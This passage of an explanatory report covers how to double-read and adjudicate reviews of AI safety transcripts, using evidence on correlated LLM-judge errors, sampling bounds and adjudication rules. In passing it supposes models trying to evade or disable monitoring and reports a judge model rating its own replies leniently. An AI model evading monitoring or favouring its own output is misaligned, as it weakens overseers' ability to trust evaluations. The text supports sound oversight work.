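A second reader's score also depends on which decisions are treated as correct. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in the review, but only 58% to 100% of the abstracts that human screeners had passed. Many of those abstracts turned out to be irrelevant, so scoring the model by its agreement with the screeners would have understated its performance. Neither comparison could count it as a success if the model kept an eligible study that the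 people had missed.

Cochrane and three partner organisations permit such tools under human oversight, provided authors can show that the tools won't compromise a review's rigour. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a model as a second "reviewer" when only one person screens abstracts, because of the 13% miss rate in the 2020 trial. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model could re-examine the abstracts that the lone reviewer excluded, with a person making every final decision.

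This arrangement suits safety reviews well because the model can add transcripts to those the reviewer has found but can't remove any. A poor model would waste the reviewer's time, but it wouldn't hide a harmful transcript the reviewer had already found. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* calls this using the model "in parallel" with the person.

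There is no agreed standard for how good a tool must be. Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that the current recommendation for every language-model tool is to "proceed with mitigations", which means either checking its output by hand or testing it within the review. Cochrane's own trial of AI tools will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The single human reviewers in the 2020 trial had a sensitivity of 86.6%, so they would have met the first requirement but probably not the second. Cochrane chose two tools for its own trial from 48 submissions and expected results in late 2026.

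### Why nine models can count as two

Adding more models may help less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

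Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlapped more when the models came from the same company. Mistakes also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same items, then:

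effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9% of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

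Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many pairs on which those people had disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found substantial overlap in judges' errors. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

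Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one set of sentences and did worse on two others. But a team needs labelled examples to know which model is best, and without them a panel may still be safer than picking one model.

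#### A medical test against clinicians

The same problem appears in a task closer to safety review. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice when they lack the facts to answer safely. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected replies from four models. The same four models then judged whether each reply had handled the gap appropriately, and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies.

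| How the judges' answers were used | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone (range of four) | 0.26 to 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| Pass if at least two approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Pass if at least three approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Pass only if all four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Pooling the four models' judgments did not clearly improve on the best single judge. The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 replies that all four models approved. The confidence intervals are wide, and Afrasyab calls the comparison exploratory. The two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies, so no judge could have matched both closely.

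Afrasyab also gives a reason not to let a model judge its own output. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, but after adjusting for this, it still seemed to favour itself by about ten percentage points, though the estimate is uncertain. Kim, Garg and colleagues likewise found that some judges overrated models from their own company. A team reviewing one company's model should therefore prefer a judge from another company, though this only reduces the overlap between the judge and the model.

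### How much to read twice

Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The first reader has a sensitivity of 87%, and so flags 87 of these and misses 13. If we ignore false alarms for simplicity, the other 9,913 transcripts are unflagged.

A second reader who takes a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts will get about one of the 13. There is also a one in four chance of getting none:

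0.9^13 = 0.25

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If a share q of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random ones include no harmful transcript is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible after a clean sample:

upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

If about 30 of the 9,913 unflagged transcripts should have been flagged, the first reader's sensitivity would be only about 74% (87 / 117).

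The calculation also assumes that the second reader recognises every harmful transcript in the sample. In the 2020 trial, a second reviewer caught about 81% of the studies that the first had missed. At that rate, a sample in which the second reader found nothing would be compatible with about 37 misses. Even with a perfect second reader, ruling out five misses would require reading about 45% of the unflagged transcripts and finding nothing.

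The table compares three plans, using the 81% figure. The last plan assumes that the team can rank transcripts by how suspicious they look, and that the top tenth contains 8 of the 13 missed ones.

| Plan | Extra transcripts read | Hours at two minutes each | Missed transcripts found (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all unflagged transcripts again | 9,913 | 330 | 10.5 |
| Read a random tenth | 991 | 33 | 1.1 |
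| Read the most suspicious tenth | 991 | 33 | 6.5 |

Full double reading finds the most, but it takes as many hours per find as the random sample. If the ranking is as good as assumed, targeted reading finds about six times as many as the random sample for the same effort. If the ranking is useless, targeted reading would do no better than the random sample.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a hospital study, suggests that a model can provide a useful ranking. An AI system picked 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, for an additional human read. The readers recalled 55 women for further tests and found 11 cancers. A random 12.4% of the mammograms would have included only one or two of those 11. With a stricter cutoff, the system would have picked 896 mammograms and still included 10 of the cancers.

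The first reader can also mark doubtful transcripts while reading, which takes almost no extra effort. But a reader won't mark a harmful transcript that looks entirely innocent, so the marks should supplement a model's ranking rather than replace it.

Targeted reading can't show how many misses remain among the transcripts nobody reread. A team could use 700 readings on suspicious transcripts and 300 on a random sample of the rest, but even if that sample contained no harmful transcripts, up to about 1% of the rest, or roughly 90 transcripts, could still be harmful. A sample this small can expose a serious failure of the first reading, but it can't show that misses are rare.

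Some claims justify full double reading anyway. For example, before anyone reports that a model never tried to disable its monitoring, two people should read every run in which it could have tried. The second reader should also check the first reader's flags for false alarms.

### Ways to settle a dispute

In breast screening, the rule for settling disputes can cancel the benefit of a good second reader. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's AI in past records from 45,602 women. When a case needed adjudication under the screening centre's rules, two human readers decided it together. The sensitivities are low because the answer key included cancers found up to 39 months later.

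| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either flag counts | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after adjudication | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity if either flag counts | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after adjudication | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The AI's lead of almost ten percentage points in sensitivity shrank to about one after adjudication. The adjudicators removed many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the adjudicators a reason to overrule it. In another 24, the AI had marked only the right place and the adjudicators still overruled it.

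Warren and colleagues also found that the change halved the number of initial human readings but increased the number of adjudications by 53%. They estimated a saving of about 40% in total reading time.

Safety teams could face the same problem if a model flags a transcript for a reason that human adjudicators can't see, such as instructions hidden in code. Having the model point to the exact passage would help, as would keeping a list of the flags that people overruled. If a new kind of harm comes to light, the team can check that list first.

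The usual ways of settling disputes suit different tasks.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Misreadings and gaps in knowledge | A confident or senior person may prevail without a better argument |
| Third reviewer | Large batches of yes-or-no labels | May share the others' blind spot |
| Majority vote | Many labels with little riding on each | Discards a lone reviewer who is right |
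| Any flag escalates | Rare and serious harm | Creates many false alarms to check |
| Delphi | Forecasts by people who differ in rank or can't meet | Slow, and can push people towards the middle |
| IDEA protocol | Probabilities and quantities | Needs a facilitator and several hours |

Suppose two reviewers label 100 transcripts, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82 transcripts and be right about 81 of those. A third, equally accurate reviewer will settle about 16 of the 18 disputes correctly, bringing the number of correct labels to 97. But disputed transcripts are usually harder than average. If the third reviewer is right about only 60% of them, the number of correct labels is 92. The third reviewer should judge each disputed transcript before reading the other two reviewers' reasons, and shouldn't know who gave which answer.

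A majority vote among models can't correct an error that most of them share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data, because the best rule depends on how the models' errors overlap.

Escalating a reply when any judge objects catches more bad replies than waiting for several judges to object. In Afrasyab's sample, the stricter clinician objected to 24 replies. Passing a reply if at least two of the four judges approved let 16 of those through. Requiring all four to approve, which is the same as escalating every objection, let 8 through, but it also stopped 3 replies that the clinician had accepted, compared with 1 under the looser rule. The Colombian law test also supports escalating every disagreement. The majority was often wrong, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions,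 so a person who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to correct nearly all the mistakes.

Delphi and the IDEA protocol are structured methods for collecting judgments from groups of experts. In Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously. A facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone may then revise their answer, usually over several rounds. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first make private estimates, usually with a lower and an upper limit, then see everyone's figures and discuss the differences. They then make second private estimates, which the facilitator averages instead of asking the group to agree.

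Suppose four experts estimate the chance that a model will try to evade monitoring within a year at 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. When they discuss their estimates, they find that the fourth expert had counted accidental gaps in the logs as evasion. With that misunderstanding corrected, the fourth expert lowers the estimate to 8%, and the average falls from about 14% to 6% without the other three changing theirs. Discussions like this are too much work for thousands of transcripts, but reasonable for the few forecasts on which a risk report depends.

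### Agreement through seniority or early disclosure

Some ways of working make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose one of the same two reviewers, who are each right 90% of the time, manages the other. If the junior reviewer sees the manager's labels first and always accepts them, the two will agree on all 100 transcripts and be right about 90, and the second reading will have added almost nothing. When they worked separately, they agreed on only 82 transcripts, but they were right about 81 of those and knew to recheck the other 18.

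People rarely defer completely to an earlier answer, but seeing it may still influence them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. In 52 readings, the first reader had missed a cancer, and the radiologists caught it in 20 of them. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so sensitivity rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%. The radiologists never judged the images without the marks, so we can't tell how many of the remaining misses were due to the marks rather than to difficult images.

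The source of the first opinion seems to matter. The odds that a radiologist overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI system as when it came from another radiologist. The radiologists may have trusted colleagues more, but some of the AI's false alarms, such as marks on harmless calcium deposits, may also have been easier to recognise.

The remedy takes little effort. Each reviewer records an answer and a reason before seeing anyone else's, and the most junior person speaks first in any discussion. The team keeps the original answers alongside the final ones. If nearly all the changes move towards one person's view, either that person is usually right or the others are deferring, and the team can check which by including a few items with known answers.

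### When to publish a split verdict

Reviewers can resolve a dispute about what a transcript contains by rereading it, and a dispute about an ambiguous rule by rewriting the rule. Other disputes remain after both reviewers have seen the same evidence and understood each other. The reviewers may expect different things of next year's models, or disagree about how much risk to accept for a useful product. In the TASTE study, nearly half of the recorded disagreements between safety researchers came from different expectations or priorities.

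Forcing agreement on such questions loses information. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% and another at 20%. Neither believes the average, 10.5%. If the company's limit is 5%, readers would also want to know that one reviewer thinks the model is well within it. A third reviewer could create a majority, but if the outcome depends on who is chosen, the majority is weak evidence about the risk.

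Adding models is unlikely to settle a forecast either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth about 2 to 2.5 independent forecasters. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions.

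A useful split verdict gives each reviewer's conclusion, the main reason for it and the evidence that would change it. For a forecast, it should also name a date and an observable result, so that others can check who was closer. Disputes about values can't be checked this way, but readers can still see which priorities led to each conclusion.

The main objection to publishing split verdicts is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a company could quote only the verdict it prefers. The company should publish its decision separately, with the name of whoever made it and the rule they followed, such as "we delay if any reviewer's estimate is above 5%". Publishing two verdicts makes sense only after the reviewers have resolved any misunderstandings and checked that they are answering the same question.

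### When one reviewer is enough, or all there is

Assigning a second reader to one model may leave another model without a reader. Suppose two experts are available for two models, each with 1,000 transcripts of which 10 are harmful. If each expert reviews a different model with a sensitivity of 87%, they find about 17 of the 20 harmful transcripts. If both review the same model, they find nearly all of its 10 but none of the other model's. When very few people can judge, say, whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, it can be better to assign each of them to a different model.

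Speed can also matter more than certainty. A reviewer who finds working attack instructions should report them immediately, and someone else can confirm the finding afterwards. Confidential evidence makes a second review harder, because a developer may let only one outsider see details of an unreleased model, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A second reviewer who sees only a redacted version can check the reasoning but not the facts behind it.

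Teams can also start with two readers and then drop to one. Cochrane recommends this for rapid reviews if the two agree closely on the first abstracts they screen, although Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues warn that the remaining reader will probably still miss some studies. For rare harms, close agreement should mean that the readers confirm each other's flags, not just that their percentage agreement is high.

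Someone working alone can use several simple safeguards. The first is to write and date the criteria, with a few borderline examples, before reading any transcripts. For example, the reviewer should decide in advance whether it counts if a model tries to help with a crime but gives useless instructions. Otherwise the reviewer can easily settle each doubtful case in favour of the expected result. The reviewer can still change the criteria later, but should record the change and recheck the earlier transcripts.

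The reviewer can also judge some transcripts again after perhaps two weeks, without looking at the first labels. With 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts in random order, this takes about three and a half hours at two minutes each. If 10 of the 50 flags change, about a fifth of all the flags are unstable. A single change among the 50 unflagged transcripts would correspond to about 200 in the whole batch, so the reviewer should reread many more of them before relying on that estimate. Cooper's second look at the rated arguments suggests that rereading can improve a lone reviewer's judgements, but it won't reveal a kind of harm that the reviewer doesn't know how to recognise. If the developer's rules allow a model to read the unflagged transcripts, having one recheck them might reveal such harm.

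Finally, the reviewer can report doubts as numbers. Suppose they flagged 60 of 10,000 transcripts with confidence, flagged 27 with some doubt and passed 33 with some doubt. The reported rate is 0.87%, with a range from 0.60% if none of the doubtful transcripts are harmful to 1.20% if all of them are. This range covers only the doubtful cases, not harmful transcripts that looked innocent, so the reviewer should also report that nobody else read the unflagged transcripts and give their own sensitivity, or state that nobody has measured it.
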